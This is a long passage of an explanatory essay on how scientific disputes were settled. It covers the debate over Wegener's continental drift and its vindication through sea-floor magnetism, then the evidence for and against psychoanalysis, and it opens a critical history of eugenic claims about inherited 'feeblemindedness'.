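The best-remembered objection concerned the two forces that Wegener proposed to explain the drift. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushed the continents, which stand higher than the ocean floor, towards the equator, and that the Moon's tidal pull dragged them west. In 1924 the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued that both forces were far too weak, and geologists today agree with him. According to Krill, the tidal drag on the whole Earth lengthens the day by only about one second every 50,000 years.

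The strength of the rock was another problem for Wegener's theory. Wegener wrote that the Andes had crumpled because the Pacific floor resisted the advancing continent, yet the same floor had to give way for the continent to advance. And earthquake waves passed through the Earth's interior as if it were solid and rigid.

Other critics disputed the geological evidence. Philip Lake, a British geologist, wrote of Wegener in 1922 that "he is not seeking truth; he is advocating a cause". The following year he argued that the South African mountains did not meet the Argentine range, as Wegener had claimed they did, because they turn north before they reach the west coast. Lake was wrong about the fit, but his objection was specific enough for others to check. At a meeting in Hull in 1922, speakers disagreed about almost everything, but they agreed, correctly, that the North Atlantic could not have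 opened as late as Wegener said.

Coleman had studied the ancient ice more closely than almost anyone, and he still rejected drift. He objected that the interior of a single huge continent would have been too dry to get enough snow, but said his main doubt was "the physical possibility of continental masses wandering apart". He had no better explanation, and he ended his 1926 book by admitting that every theory of ice ages he had considered had failed at some point.

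### Whether the lack of a mechanism explains the rejection

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes says it is false that geologists rejected drift because Wegener could not explain what moved the continents, though this is the usual account. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* still calls the lack of an explanation his major problem. Oreskes's *Continental Drift* describes a lively international debate about mechanisms during the 1920s. Reginald Daly of Harvard proposed that continents slid downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat periodically melted the rock beneath the continents, allowing even small forces to move them.

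The British geologist Arthur Holmes came closest to the modern view. By about 1930 he had proposed that radioactive heat drives convection in the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust. Hot rock rises under the ocean ridges, spreads sideways carrying the continents with it, and sinks at the deep trenches. Holmes answered the evidence from earthquake waves by pointing out that rock can be rigid under the sudden stress of an earthquake and still flow under stresses that last millions of years. Many geologists read his papers, and some thought he had found the cause of drift, but opposition in the United States did not weaken.

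Scientists accepted other phenomena without knowing their causes. Coleman did not doubt that ice ages had happened, although he could not explain them. After the theory of a shrinking Earth failed, geologists had no agreed cause for mountain building, but they still accepted that the Alps had folded. Wegener made the same point in 1920. He was certain that continents had moved but called his ideas about the causes tentative. He said that if observations showed the movement, people had to accept it whether or not they could explain it.

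Oreskes is right that the lack of a mechanism cannot explain why the rejection lasted. Holmes's proposal was available for thirty years before most American geologists accepted drift. But the older view is partly right for the 1920s. Jeffreys argued that known physics ruled out the movement Wegener described, not merely that its cause was unknown, and no comparable argument existed against ice ages. Coleman's stated reasons show that this mattered to at least one well-informed critic. Holmes showed that drift was possible, but nobody could yet test whether his currents existed deep in the Earth.

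Wegener weakened his own case by abandoning some of his best ideas. In 1912 he had suggested that currents inside the Earth moved the continents, and that the Mid-Atlantic Ridge stood high because fresh, hot rock was rising there as the ocean widened. Both ideas were essentially correct. Krill recounts that Wegener gave up his account of the ridge by 1915, apparently because expeditions had reported continental rock there, and did not mention the currents in his next three editions.

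### The United States, Europe and the southern hemisphere

Americans and Europeans had the same information about forces, so this cannot explain why their reactions differed. Oreskes gives three reasons why Americans were more hostile. American geologists believed in weighing several hypotheses at once and staying close to the observations, and Wegener seemed to have begun with a grand theory and then looked for support. They had also predicted gravity across their country with great precision using a version of isostasy in which the crust balances through differences in density instead of thickness. Drift would have squeezed the crust and changed its thickness, which seemed to contradict that version. Finally, American geologists interpreted the past by assuming it resembled the present. If the continents had once been arranged completely differently, a fossil animal might no longer be a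 reliable guide to the climate it had lived in.

These reasons had merit. The gravity predictions were accurate, and the preference for cautious theories had served geologists well. But they led many Americans to accept a weaker explanation than drift. In the early 1930s Willis and the fossil expert Charles Schuchert proposed that narrow strips of land like Panama had repeatedly risen between the continents and sunk. The only evidence for most of these strips was the fossil distribution they were meant to explain.

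Geography and language also mattered. Dutch points out in *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* that few North American geologists worked in the southern hemisphere, where the evidence was clearest. Wegener's book did not appear in English until 1924, after Lake's hostile reviews. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes historians' frequent claim that a 1926 symposium in New York turned American opinion, on the grounds that Americans had already discussed drift extensively. It adds that the hostile papers at the symposium did not justify rejecting every form of drift.

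Europe was more receptive. Alpine geologists already accepted that rocks had moved sideways over great distances, and according to Krill the theory had a favourable reception in Germany. But Wegener's 1920 preface describes fierce attacks by three German-speaking geologists. British geologists were split. Lake and Jeffreys opposed the theory, while Holmes supported it. John Evans, a president of the Geological Society of London, helped publish the English translation so that Wegener could state his own case.

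Krill describes geologists in the southern hemisphere as mostly positive about drift. Du Toit certainly was, and in 1937 he published *Our Wandering Continents*, a book of geological evidence for it. But *Nature* reported in 1923 that the geologists at a discussion in South Africa had suspended judgement. Familiarity with the rocks made people more willing to consider drift but did not always convince them.

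### Magnetism in old rocks

The dispute reopened in the 1950s because of research into the Earth's magnetic field. When lava cools, its iron minerals become magnetised in the direction of the field at that place and time. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the magnetic poles, so its tilt indicates latitude. Averaged over thousands of years, the relationship is:

tangent of the tilt = 2 × tangent of the latitude

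A tilt of 49 degrees therefore corresponds to a latitude of 30 degrees. If a geologist finds that tilt in undisturbed rock at 50 degrees north, the rock probably formed much closer to the equator.

British groups led by Patrick Blackett in London and Keith Runcorn in Cambridge and later Newcastle found many such mismatches. At first, the results could also be explained by the poles moving while the continents stayed in place. But in that case, rocks of the same age on every continent would point to the same pole. The poles calculated from European and North American rocks followed separate tracks, which came much closer together if the Atlantic was closed. By the late 1950s, Oreskes writes, measurements from India and Australia also favoured moving continents. Sceptics could still question whether rocks kept their original magnetism for hundreds of millions of years.

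In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess revived the idea of convection. He proposed that new ocean floor forms at the ridges, moves away on both sides and descends into the mantle at the trenches. Robert Dietz, another American, named the process sea-floor spreading. Hess's proposal removed the problem of how a continent could plough through solid rock, because the continent and the nearby ocean floor moved together. Hess still had no direct test, and he called his paper an essay in "geopoetry".

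### The prediction of magnetic stripes

The test of Hess's idea relied on the discovery that Earth's magnetic field has repeatedly reversed, swapping north and south. If new seafloor is always forming at a ridge, each strip should record the direction of the field at the time it formed. Parallel stripes of normally and reversely magnetized rock should therefore lie symmetrically on either side of the ridge.

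Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, submitted this idea to *Nature* early in 1963. The journal rejected it, saying it had no room. The *Journal of Geophysical Research* also turned it down, after a referee remarked that it was better suited to a cocktail party than to a serious publication. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge reached the same idea independently and published it in *Nature* that September. Their paper discussed a new survey of a ridge in the Indian Ocean, whereas Morley relied on data others had published. This may partly explain the different treatment, but both papers made the same central argument, and it was correct.

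Ship surveys had already found magnetic stripes off the west coast of North America, so the stripes were not a novel prediction. But nobody had shown that they were symmetrical around a ridge, or that their widths matched the dates of the reversals. Geologists got those dates from lava on land, where they could measure both a rock's magnetism and its age.

The calculation is simple. On a ridge in the South Pacific, the central stripe of normally magnetised rock extends about 35 kilometres on each side. The field last reversed about 780,000 years ago, so rock at the edge of the stripe must be that old. Since 35 kilometres is 3,500,000 centimetres, the speed is:

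3,500,000 cm ÷ 780,000 years ≈ 4.5 cm per year

The sea floor on the other side of the ridge moves away equally fast, so the two sides separate by about 9 centimetres a year. If the speed has been steady, other stripes can test the theory, because one stripe is enough to calculate the speed and lava on land gives the dates of the other reversals. Reversals also took place about 2.6 and 3.6 million years ago, so at 4.5 centimetres a year the edges of those stripes should be about 117 and 162 kilometres from the ridge.

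The first comparisons were only partly successful. In 1965 Vine and the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson examined a ridge near Vancouver Island and found that the magnetic stripes had good symmetry, but their widths suggested that the seafloor had spread at varying speeds. Vine then learned that American researchers had found a brief additional period of normal magnetism, about a million years ago, in lava from New Mexico. With that period included, the stripes fitted a constant speed. This improvement was more convincing because the researchers had not been trying to rescue his theory.

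In 1966 Walter Pitman, at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, studied magnetic profiles that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across the South Pacific ridge. The two halves of one profile were nearly mirror images, and the positions of its stripes matched the known magnetic reversals. His colleague Neil Opdyke found the same sequence of reversals in cores of mud from the sea bed. Three separate records, from lava on land, layers of sediment and the ocean floor, now matched. Some of the strongest evidence for drift had come from an institution where many senior scientists had opposed it.

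### The earthquake test

The magnetic stripes showed that the ocean floor was spreading, but they did not rule out every rival theory. EGU's *Plate Tectonics and Ocean Drilling* notes that some scientists believed the whole Earth was expanding, which would also create new floor. Earthquakes provided a separate way to check how the pieces of crust were moving.

Long faults cut across ocean ridges, and the crest on one side of a fault may lie hundreds of kilometres from the crest on the other. In 1965 Wilson proposed that the pieces of ridge had been offset from the start, and that the faults, which he named transform faults, let new sea floor slide past the floor on the other side as it leaves each crest. The more obvious explanation had been that the faults broke a straight ridge and pulled the pieces apart.

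The two explanations predict movement in opposite directions. Suppose a ridge runs north to south, and its northern part lies west of its southern part. If the fault had pulled the two parts apart, the rock north of the fault would be moving west relative to the rock south of it. On Wilson's account, the rock between the two crests moves away from the crest on its own side of the fault, so it moves east on the northern side and west on the southern side. He also expected earthquakes only on the stretch of the fault between the crests, because beyond it the seafloor on both sides moves in the same direction.

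Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Lamont, tested this in 1967. He worked out which way the rock had slipped using data from a new worldwide network of instruments, which the United States had built to detect nuclear tests. In all ten earthquakes he analysed on these faults, the rock had slipped in the direction Wilson predicted. Dutch adds that earlier maps had shown earthquakes along the Mid-Atlantic Ridge spread over a broad zone, but the network showed that they lay in a very narrow band along the central valley and the transform faults.

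In 1967 and 1968 Daniel McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, and Jason Morgan at Princeton, showed that rigid plates rotating on a sphere could account for the movements. Seismologists traced slabs of ocean floor descending beneath the trenches, so the Earth did not have to be expanding to make room for new ocean floor. The drilling ship *Glomar Challenger* began work in 1968 and found that the oldest sediment on the Atlantic floor became steadily older with distance from the ridge. By then most specialists were convinced, and 1968 is a reasonable date for the theory's acceptance, although surveys show that individual geologists changed their minds at different times. It is harder to date a change in practice, because little medicine, law or engineering had depended on the answer.

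### What survived of Wegener's theory

Wegener was vindicated on his central claim fifty-six years after his first lecture and thirty-eight years after he died in Greenland. He was right that the continents had once formed a single landmass, that South America and Africa had been joined where he said, that the ancient ice had covered one region, and that the Himalayas had formed as India pressed into Asia. Plate tectonics replaced almost everything he said about how this happened. Continents are part of plates about 100 kilometres thick, most of which also include ocean floor, and they move with these plates rather than pushing through the ocean floor as he thought. Movement in the mantle drives the plates. He was wrong about the forces that move continents, the speed at which Greenland was moving, and the date the North Atlantic opened, which he put too late.

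Some geologists accepted the new theory only in part. Dutch describes sceptics who conceded that plates had moved during the last 200 million years, the period recorded in the ocean floor, but not earlier. Rudolf Trümpy, a leading Swiss geologist, told his students in the late 1960s that the theory was interesting but did not work for the Alps. In 2001 he wrote that he was ashamed of having been slow to see its promise, and that it had improved the understanding of the Alps.

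Others rejected drift outright. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* reports that in 1974 A. A. and H. A. Meyerhoff were still arguing that the sea floor dated from the Archaean, more than 2.5 billion years ago. They also cited Jeffreys, who considered his mathematical law for how rock deforms under prolonged stress "fatal" to convection in the mantle. Jeffreys had been right in 1924 that the forces Wegener proposed could not move continents, and he opposed drift until his death in 1989.

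## Psychoanalysis, 1900 to the present

Psychoanalysis is both a theory of the mind and a treatment for mental disorders. Sigmund Freud, a Viennese neurologist, began developing both in the 1890s, and his first major book on the theory, *The Interpretation of Dreams*, is dated 1900. Most of psychoanalysts' evidence came from private conversations between an analyst and a patient, so they had no record comparable to the sea-floor surveys that ended the dispute over continental drift. By the 1950s Freud's followers led American psychiatry. They lost that position around 1980, although modern treatments descended from Freud's have since done well in trials.

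### Four claims that can be judged separately

Freud's broadest claim was that much of mental life is unconscious. Others had said so before him, but he used the idea to explain the neuroses, a group of disorders that then included hysteria, phobias, obsessions and severe anxiety. He thought a neurosis came from a conflict, usually sexual and rooted in childhood, that the patient had repressed, or pushed out of consciousness.

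His third claim was that free association could uncover the repressed cause. Patients say whatever comes to mind, however trivial or embarrassing, and the analyst follows their thoughts back to it. Finally, he claimed that the treatment cures by insight. Patients resist learning what they have repressed, and they transfer old feelings about their parents onto the analyst. By working through those feelings, they come to understand the conflict and no longer need the symptom.

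One of Freud's own cases shows that evidence can confirm an event in a patient's life without confirming that it caused her illness. A young woman was afraid to go out and could not bear to stay at home alone. During her analysis she said she had noticed signs of affection between her mother and a wealthy family friend. Freud concluded that she had fallen ill to keep her mother at home and away from the man. The mother ended the treatment, and years later a colleague told Freud that the affair was common knowledge. This was independent evidence that the affair was real, but it did not show that the affair had caused the daughter's fear.

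### How analysts came to lead American psychiatry

Freud lectured in the United States in 1909, and his followers founded an international association the next year. During the 1920s they set up training institutes, where future analysts had to undergo analysis themselves. Some institutes published their patients' results, but according to Meyersohn, in *Revisiting Freud's “Discrediting”*, they had largely stopped by the 1940s. When the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig wrote that his laboratory had confirmed the theory of repression, Freud replied that such tests were superfluous.

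Many analysts fled Nazi persecution for the United States in the 1930s. In 1938 the American Psychoanalytic Association proposed a rule that restricted training almost entirely to physicians. The rule tied psychoanalysis to the prestige of medicine and kept most research psychologists out. Meyersohn writes that for a few decades the head of a psychiatry department often had to be an analyst. A layperson looking for eminent psychiatrists in the 1950s would have found many who endorsed Freud. Their endorsement was weak evidence that he was right, because analytic training had helped them become eminent.

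### Popper's charge that the theory forbids nothing

Karl Popper grew up in Vienna and worked briefly with Alfred Adler, a former follower of Freud who had founded a rival school. In 1919 he told Adler about a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and credited his "thousandfold experience". Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalled replying that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience.

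Popper illustrated the problem with two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dies trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, the redirection of a forbidden impulse towards a worthy end. Popper could think of no behaviour that a Freudian could not explain. Einstein, by contrast, had predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by a particular amount, and observations of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that he was wrong. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation and that Freud's ruled out none.

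Popper criticized psychoanalysis as untestable. He did not say that everything in Freud was false, and he thought much of it was important and might one day become part of a testable psychology. But he denied that analysts' observations of their patients supported the theory, because analysts had never agreed in advance what would count against it.

Philosophers soon pointed out that the charge could mean either that the theory had no testable consequences or that its supporters refused to accept evidence against it. Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, sets out the replies. Ernest Nagel agreed with Popper that the theory was untestable, because he thought Freud's language was so loose that nobody could decide what followed from it. Wesley Salmon disagreed, arguing that a man with unconscious hostility towards his father might express it in many ways, so no single act could disprove the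 hostility, but his behaviour as a whole could.

### Grünbaum's reply and the "tally argument"

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, became the most thorough critic of both Popper and Freud. He thought Popper's drowning example failed because a good psychological theory ought to explain both why some people murder children and why others rescue them. In his view, the explanations are too easy only if analysts may invent whatever facts they need about the two men, and Popper had not shown that Freud's theory allowed this more than physics does.

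Grünbaum also found cases in which Freud had accepted that he could be wrong. In 1895 Freud stated what finding would refute his account of anxiety neurosis. In 1897 he gave up his theory that sexual abuse in childhood caused hysteria, partly because it implied that an implausible number of fathers were abusers. If Freud could discover that one of his theories was wrong, at least that theory was testable.

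Grünbaum's own objection was that the evidence was poor. Von Eckardt illustrates Grünbaum's view of causal evidence with people who have colds, drink a lot of coffee for two weeks and recover. However many such cases a doctor collects, they do not show that coffee cures colds, because people who drink none may recover just as often. Similarly, an analyst who finds repressed sexual conflicts in a hundred neurotic patients cannot show that these conflicts cause neurosis without comparing the patients with people who are not neurotic.

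Suggestion made matters worse, because patients want to please their analysts and may produce the dreams and memories that the analysts expect. In *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum (1986) concluded that observations made during treatment therefore lose much of their value as evidence. He added that even if the observations were sound, free association would not support the theory. If a patient's thoughts lead from a symptom to a memory, the two are connected in the patient's mind now, but the memory may not have caused the symptom.

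Freud knew about the objection from suggestion and answered it in a lecture in 1917. He said that an analyst could easily persuade a patient to believe a false theory, but that this would influence only the patient's intellect and not the illness. The conflict would be resolved only if the analyst's interpretations matched, or "tallied" with, something real in the patient. Grünbaum called this the tally argument and reconstructed it as follows:

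1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neuroses.
2. Patients need this correct insight to achieve a lasting cure.
3. Psychoanalysis does produce lasting cures.
4. Therefore the interpretations given to cured patients are correct, and suggestion cannot explain the cures.

The argument would turn every cure into evidence for the theory. But its first two premises imply that nobody can recover permanently from a neurosis without psychoanalysis, and people do. Some improve without treatment and others with rival therapies. The third premise is also doubtful without a comparison group. Grünbaum argued that analysts had never ruled out that their treatment was a placebo, which works through patients' expectations or the attention they receive.

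*Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?* denies that Freud relied on this argument as heavily as Grünbaum claimed, and adds that the same reasoning would make modern evangelists sophisticated methodologists. Freud also said in the same lecture that patients with paranoia and dementia, whom he considered immune to an analyst's influence, described the same fantasies and symbols he had found in neurotic patients. That would have been useful independent support, but he had not arranged for anyone unfamiliar with his theory to interpret what those patients said. The case against the tally argument is strong, but it does not refute every argument Freud made.

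### Cioffi's objection to both philosophers

Frank Cioffi, another philosopher, thought that Popper and Grünbaum were asking the wrong question. In *Was Freud a Pseudoscientist?*, published by Butterflies and Wheels, he argued that a theory can be testable and still be pseudoscience. Astrologers, for example, make predictions that researchers have tested and found false. Holding on to a theory despite contrary evidence is not always wrong either, since some scientists who did so were later vindicated.

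Cioffi accused Freud of claiming to have tested theories he had not tested. He compared Freud to J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, who supposedly prepared two verdicts before tapping a suspect's telephone, "subversive" for suspects who said something incriminating and "cunning subversive" for those who did not. This wrongly treated the lack of incriminating remarks as proof of guilt, when it should have left the question open. Freud wrote that sexuality was the key to the neuroses and that "I never find it otherwise", but he did not clearly explain what would have counted as finding it otherwise.

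Grünbaum replied in an interview, Simply Charly's *Testing Freud* (2010), that Cioffi had misrepresented him and that he had never said testability was enough to make a theory scientific. He avoided the word "pseudoscience" because philosophers had failed to define it, and asked only whether good evidence supported the theory. He had also examined a 1970 version of Cioffi's charge and concluded that Cioffi had misread several passages in which Freud did respond to evidence.

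Cioffi and Grünbaum disagreed more about Freud than about his theory. Neither thought that Freud's clinical reports established it. Cioffi's point matters most to someone who has to decide at the time whom to trust, because readers of a case history rely on the analyst to report fairly what the patient said. Grünbaum's examples show that Freud sometimes changed his mind, but not that he would have given up the central claim about sexuality.

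Defenders answer that the philosophers have overlooked experiments. Meyersohn points out that psychologists now regularly use brain scans and priming (showing people something that may affect their later responses without their noticing) to test for unconscious emotion, which critics once considered untestable. This is a fair reply to the claim that nothing in psychoanalysis is testable. It gives less support to the idea of repression, because a person can process a picture unconsciously without having pushed a sexual conflict out of consciousness. Some well-known priming results have also failed to replicate.

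### Eysenck's comparison of recovery rates

The third premise of the tally argument, that psychoanalysis produces cures, was easier to investigate. Hans Eysenck, a psychologist in London, tried to do so in *The Effects of Psychotherapy* (1952) by comparing published recovery rates. He combined 19 studies covering more than 7,000 neurotic patients. His comparison groups, who had received little or no formal psychotherapy, were patients in New York state hospitals and 500 people who had claimed disability payments from an insurance company.

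| Group | Recovered or improved |
|---|---|
| Psychoanalysis, counting those who left early as failures | 44% |
| Psychoanalysis, patients who finished treatment | about 66% |
| Other ("eclectic") psychotherapy | 64% |
| New York state hospitals, 1917–1934 | 72% |
| Insurance claimants, within two years | 72% |

Eysenck's two success rates for psychoanalysis, 44 and 66 per cent, differ because about a third of the patients stopped treatment early. The lower rate counts them as failures, and the higher rate leaves them out. Eysenck concluded that about two-thirds of neurotic patients improve within two years whether or not they have psychotherapy. He said that his figures "fail to prove" that psychotherapy helps, which is weaker than saying that they prove it does not.

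The comparison had serious flaws, some of which he acknowledged. Nobody had assigned patients to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in how ill they were, and the hospitals probably had looser standards for improvement. The supposedly untreated insurance claimants also saw their doctors regularly, who gave them sedatives, advice and reassurance.

Small decisions about how to count also greatly affected the results. In 1971 the American psychologist Allen Bergin showed that other reasonable definitions of improvement raised the figure for psychoanalysis to 83 per cent, and he found studies in which only about 30 per cent of untreated patients had recovered. Later researchers estimated that half of psychotherapy patients improve within 8 weeks, compared with only 2 per cent of Eysenck's untreated patients. This comparison has the same basic weakness as Eysenck's original,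 because the therapy patients came from a separate group.

Controlled studies gave a better answer. National Elf Service's *Psychotherapy for adult depression* describes how Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass combined such studies in 1977 and found that the average patient who received psychotherapy fared better than 75 per cent of the untreated patients. The effect size was about 0.68, meaning the two groups' averages differed by 0.68 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary.

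Even that figure was probably too high. In 2018 Pim Cuijpers and colleagues reassessed trials of psychotherapy for adult depression and found an effect size of 0.70. Correcting for weak study designs and unpublished results reduced it to 0.31, which would put the average treated patient ahead of about 62 per cent of untreated patients. The team concluded that Eysenck was probably wrong, but that this was still uncertain.

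Eysenck's reputation has suffered because of his papers with Ronald Grossarth-Maticek, which claimed that personality strongly affected the risk of dying from cancer or heart disease. In 2019 an inquiry at King's College London judged 26 of them unsafe, and journals later retracted more than a dozen. They are a reason to check his other work carefully, but the 1952 article used published figures that others could recount, and its known faults are in the comparisons it made.

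### How psychoanalysis lost its authority

Drugs were the first major challenge to psychoanalysis. Chlorpromazine came into use for psychosis in the 1950s, and antidepressants soon followed. In 1968 the psychiatrist Philip May reported a trial at a California hospital in which 228 patients with schizophrenia received one of five treatments. Those who took antipsychotic drugs did much better than those who had psychotherapy alone, and adding psychotherapy to the drugs made little difference. The failure of psychotherapy was consistent with Freud's view that analysis did not work for such patients, though American analysts had treated them anyway.

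Rival therapies came partly from within the movement. Aaron Beck, who had trained as an analyst, set out to confirm the analytic idea that depression is anger turned against oneself. He expected hostility in his patients' dreams, but found mostly loss and failure. He then developed cognitive therapy, in which patients learn to notice and question their gloomy beliefs. It later merged with methods for changing behaviour to form cognitive behavioural therapy, or CBT. A course usually lasted a few months and followed a manual, so researchers could test it much more easily than an analysis that took years.

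In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-III, the third edition of its manual of diagnoses. The previous edition had described neuroses in partly Freudian terms, as anxiety that patients controlled through unconscious defences. The new one defined disorders by lists of symptoms and no longer used neurosis as a main category. Psychiatrists had often given the same patient different diagnoses, and the editors wanted them to agree. A psychiatrist could now diagnose and treat depression without considering Freud's explanations, although the editors had not shown that these were false.

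A lawsuit then raised the question of whether doctors could rely on psychoanalysis alone. In 1979 Rafael Osheroff, a kidney specialist with severe depression, entered Chestnut Lodge, a private hospital in Maryland known for analytic treatment. The staff gave him intensive psychotherapy for about seven months but no antidepressants, and he got worse. His family moved him to another hospital, where doctors gave him drugs, and within about three months he was well enough to leave. Osheroff sued Chestnut Lodge, but the two sides settled in 1987, so no court decided what treatment psychiatrists owed such patients.

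Osheroff's case made psychiatrists argue publicly about evidence, though one man's recovery could not show which treatment worked better in general. Gerald Klerman, who had served as an expert for Osheroff, said that patients had a right to treatments that had succeeded in controlled trials. Alan Stone, a psychiatrist at Harvard, objected that one school should not use the law to impose its standards on another. By then most American psychiatrists had accepted controlled trials as the standard of evidence. 1980 is a reasonable date for the end of analysts' leadership.

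Academic psychologists had never been as committed to Freud. In 1999 Richard Robins, Samuel Gosling and Kenneth Craik examined publications and citations in leading journals and found that mainstream psychologists had virtually ignored psychoanalytic research for decades. Andy Yeung later calculated that the share of psychology papers citing Freud fell from about 3 per cent in the late 1950s to about 1 per cent in the 2010s. Citation counts can't show whether Freud was right, and they would miss any of his ideas that psychologists now use under other names, but they do show that few researchers were building on his work.

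### What recent trials show

Most trials now test psychodynamic therapy, a family of treatments descended from psychoanalysis. Patients usually sit facing the therapist once or twice a week, often for less than a year, and talk about recurring feelings and relationships. Far fewer trials have tested classical analysis, in which patients lie on a couch several times a week for years.

In 2023 Falk Leichsenring and colleagues reviewed recent meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many trials). They found that psychodynamic therapy reduced symptoms more than control conditions did in depression, anxiety, personality disorders and disorders with physical symptoms. They rated the evidence as high-quality for depression and disorders with physical symptoms, and moderate for the other two. They also found moderate evidence that psychodynamic therapy worked as well as other established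 therapies.

Any difference in effectiveness between therapies appears to be small. In 2017 Christiane Steinert and colleagues combined 23 trials that compared psychodynamic therapy with treatments of proven effectiveness, mostly CBT. The other treatments did better by 0.15 standard deviations, which was within the 0.25 margin the researchers had chosen to count as equivalent. In 2023 Cuijpers and colleagues found a similar pattern across 409 trials of CBT for depression. CBT had an effect size of 0.79 against control conditions such as waiting lists and usual care, but only 0.06 against all other psychotherapies together. Many of those psychotherapies were not based on Freud's ideas, so the second figure is only indirect evidence about psychodynamic therapy.

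These results have several weaknesses. Leichsenring and Steinert specialise in psychodynamic therapy, and researchers tend to get better results for treatments they favour. People on a waiting list may put off trying to get better, which makes any treatment compared with waiting look more effective. Patients and therapists also know which therapy they are using, so expectations can affect the results. CBT trials share most of these problems, and correcting for them would probably reduce the estimated effects of both treatments.

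Supporters of psychodynamic therapy think trials underestimate it. Meyersohn, writing in a magazine for analysts, cites more than 300 trials in which it did as well as or better than other treatments, but objects that trials often exclude people with several disorders and fail to measure changes in work and relationships. She also reports that 40 to 70 per cent of CBT patients relapse into major depression within a year, but without a matching figure for psychodynamic patients, this does not show that psychodynamic patients do better.

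Success in trials would not confirm Freud's theory of causes. CBT therapists do not look for repressed sexual conflicts, and their patients improve about as much. The benefit may come from insight, but it could also come from a good relationship with the therapist, practice in facing difficult feelings or the expectation of getting better. Similarly, Semmelweis's chlorine prevented deaths even though he was wrong that decaying matter caused the disease.

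### A split verdict, claim by claim

The claim that much of mental life is unconscious has survived. Psychologists accept that people perceive, remember and make decisions partly without awareness. Meyersohn counts this as a success for Freud, along with the importance of childhood and the value of long-term therapy. But Freud's version was more specific than what researchers have confirmed. He held that the mind actively keeps forbidden wishes out of consciousness and that those wishes return as symptoms.

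The claim that repressed sexual conflict causes neuroses is discredited as a general theory. Researchers stopped relying on it because decades of case histories had not provided the comparisons needed to support it, and because they could study and treat the same disorders without it. No single experiment refuted it. Many analysts have also abandoned Freud's account of sexuality, including penis envy.

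Free association has fared no better as a way of discovering causes, for the reasons Grünbaum gave, though it may still help a patient to talk. The results for the claim about treatment are mixed. Psychodynamic therapy helps many people, but nobody has shown that it works by revealing the true origin of their symptoms.

The literary critic Frederick Crews, once a Freudian himself, rejected this kind of division. In *Why Freud Should Be Dead*, he called psychoanalysis the most ingenious pseudoscience ever devised, because Freud had built the theory so that anyone who doubted it could be diagnosed as "resisting" the truth. Crews was answering the journalist John Horgan, who had argued in Scientific American's *Why Freud Still Isn't Dead* that psychoanalysis endures because no science of the mind is good enough to replace it. Crews replied that the lack of a better theory is no reason to keep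 a baseless one. He was right, but his point does not count against the trials, which tested whether patients improved and did not depend on Freud's honesty.

Present-day analysts say that they abandoned much of Freud long ago and that Crews was attacking a discipline that no longer exists. Crews accepted that they had dropped many of Freud's ideas, but asked whether they had also changed how they judge evidence and whether their institutes now teach scientific method. The answer varies. Meyersohn describes growing interest in research, but also a task force that spent a year around 1999 working out how to bring more research into New York University's postdoctoral programme in psychoanalysis. The programme's governing body rejected the proposal.

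## Eugenics and the inheritance of "feeblemindedness", 1910 to the 1960s

Eugenics was a movement to improve human populations biologically by influencing who had children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and by the 1910s the movement had organised support on both sides of the Atlantic. As with psychoanalysis, eminent professionals backed its claims before anyone had tested them against a proper comparison group. But eugenics influenced the law much more than psychoanalysis did, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic statutes.

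Much of the case for sterilisation relied on a claim by the biologist Charles Davenport and the psychologist Henry Goddard that "feeblemindedness" was a single trait, inherited as simply as seed colour in peas. The word, now obsolete and offensive, was a loose label for people whom doctors, teachers or officials judged to have low intelligence.

### The theory and the pedigrees

Davenport and Goddard took their theory from Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, which biologists had rediscovered in 1900. In modern terms, everyone has two copies of a gene, one from each parent. If feeblemindedness comes from a recessive defect in one gene, only people with two defective copies are feebleminded. People with one defective copy seem normal but are carriers, who on average pass that copy to half their children. Two carriers should therefore have a feebleminded child one time in four. Two feebleminded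 parents have only defective copies to pass on, so all their children should be feebleminded. This last prediction is the strictest, because a single normal child contradicts it.

Davenport founded the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910 to collect evidence. *‘Almost nothing is firmly established’* (Chaney, Marks and Wynter, 2024) reports that 257 field workers gathered family histories to add to records from asylums, prisons, schools and insurance companies. Allen explains in *Flaws in Eugenics Research* that few doctors or hospitals kept systematic records at the time, and that researchers could seldom interview anyone from more than two or three generations back. They relied on what relatives and neighbours remembered.

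Allen (2011), in *Eugenics and Modern Biology*, quotes from a field worker's study of the Dack family in Pennsylvania. The field worker never met William Dack, who had died almost fifty years earlier, but a few old settlers remembered him as "a peculiar, silly old fellow" who drank and stole sheep. She met James Dack and judged from his conversation that he had a "child-like mind". Researchers turned descriptions like these into family charts and looked for Mendel's ratios in the charts.

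The theory also influenced how the researchers filled in the gaps. If two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, the researchers assumed that both were carriers and searched the family's past for someone who could count as feebleminded. They could usually find one because the descriptions were so vague. A comparison with ordinary families would have shown how little finding such a relative proved. In 1895, in Switzerland, Jenny Koller had looked for a family history of mental illness among healthy people and found one in 59 per cent of cases.

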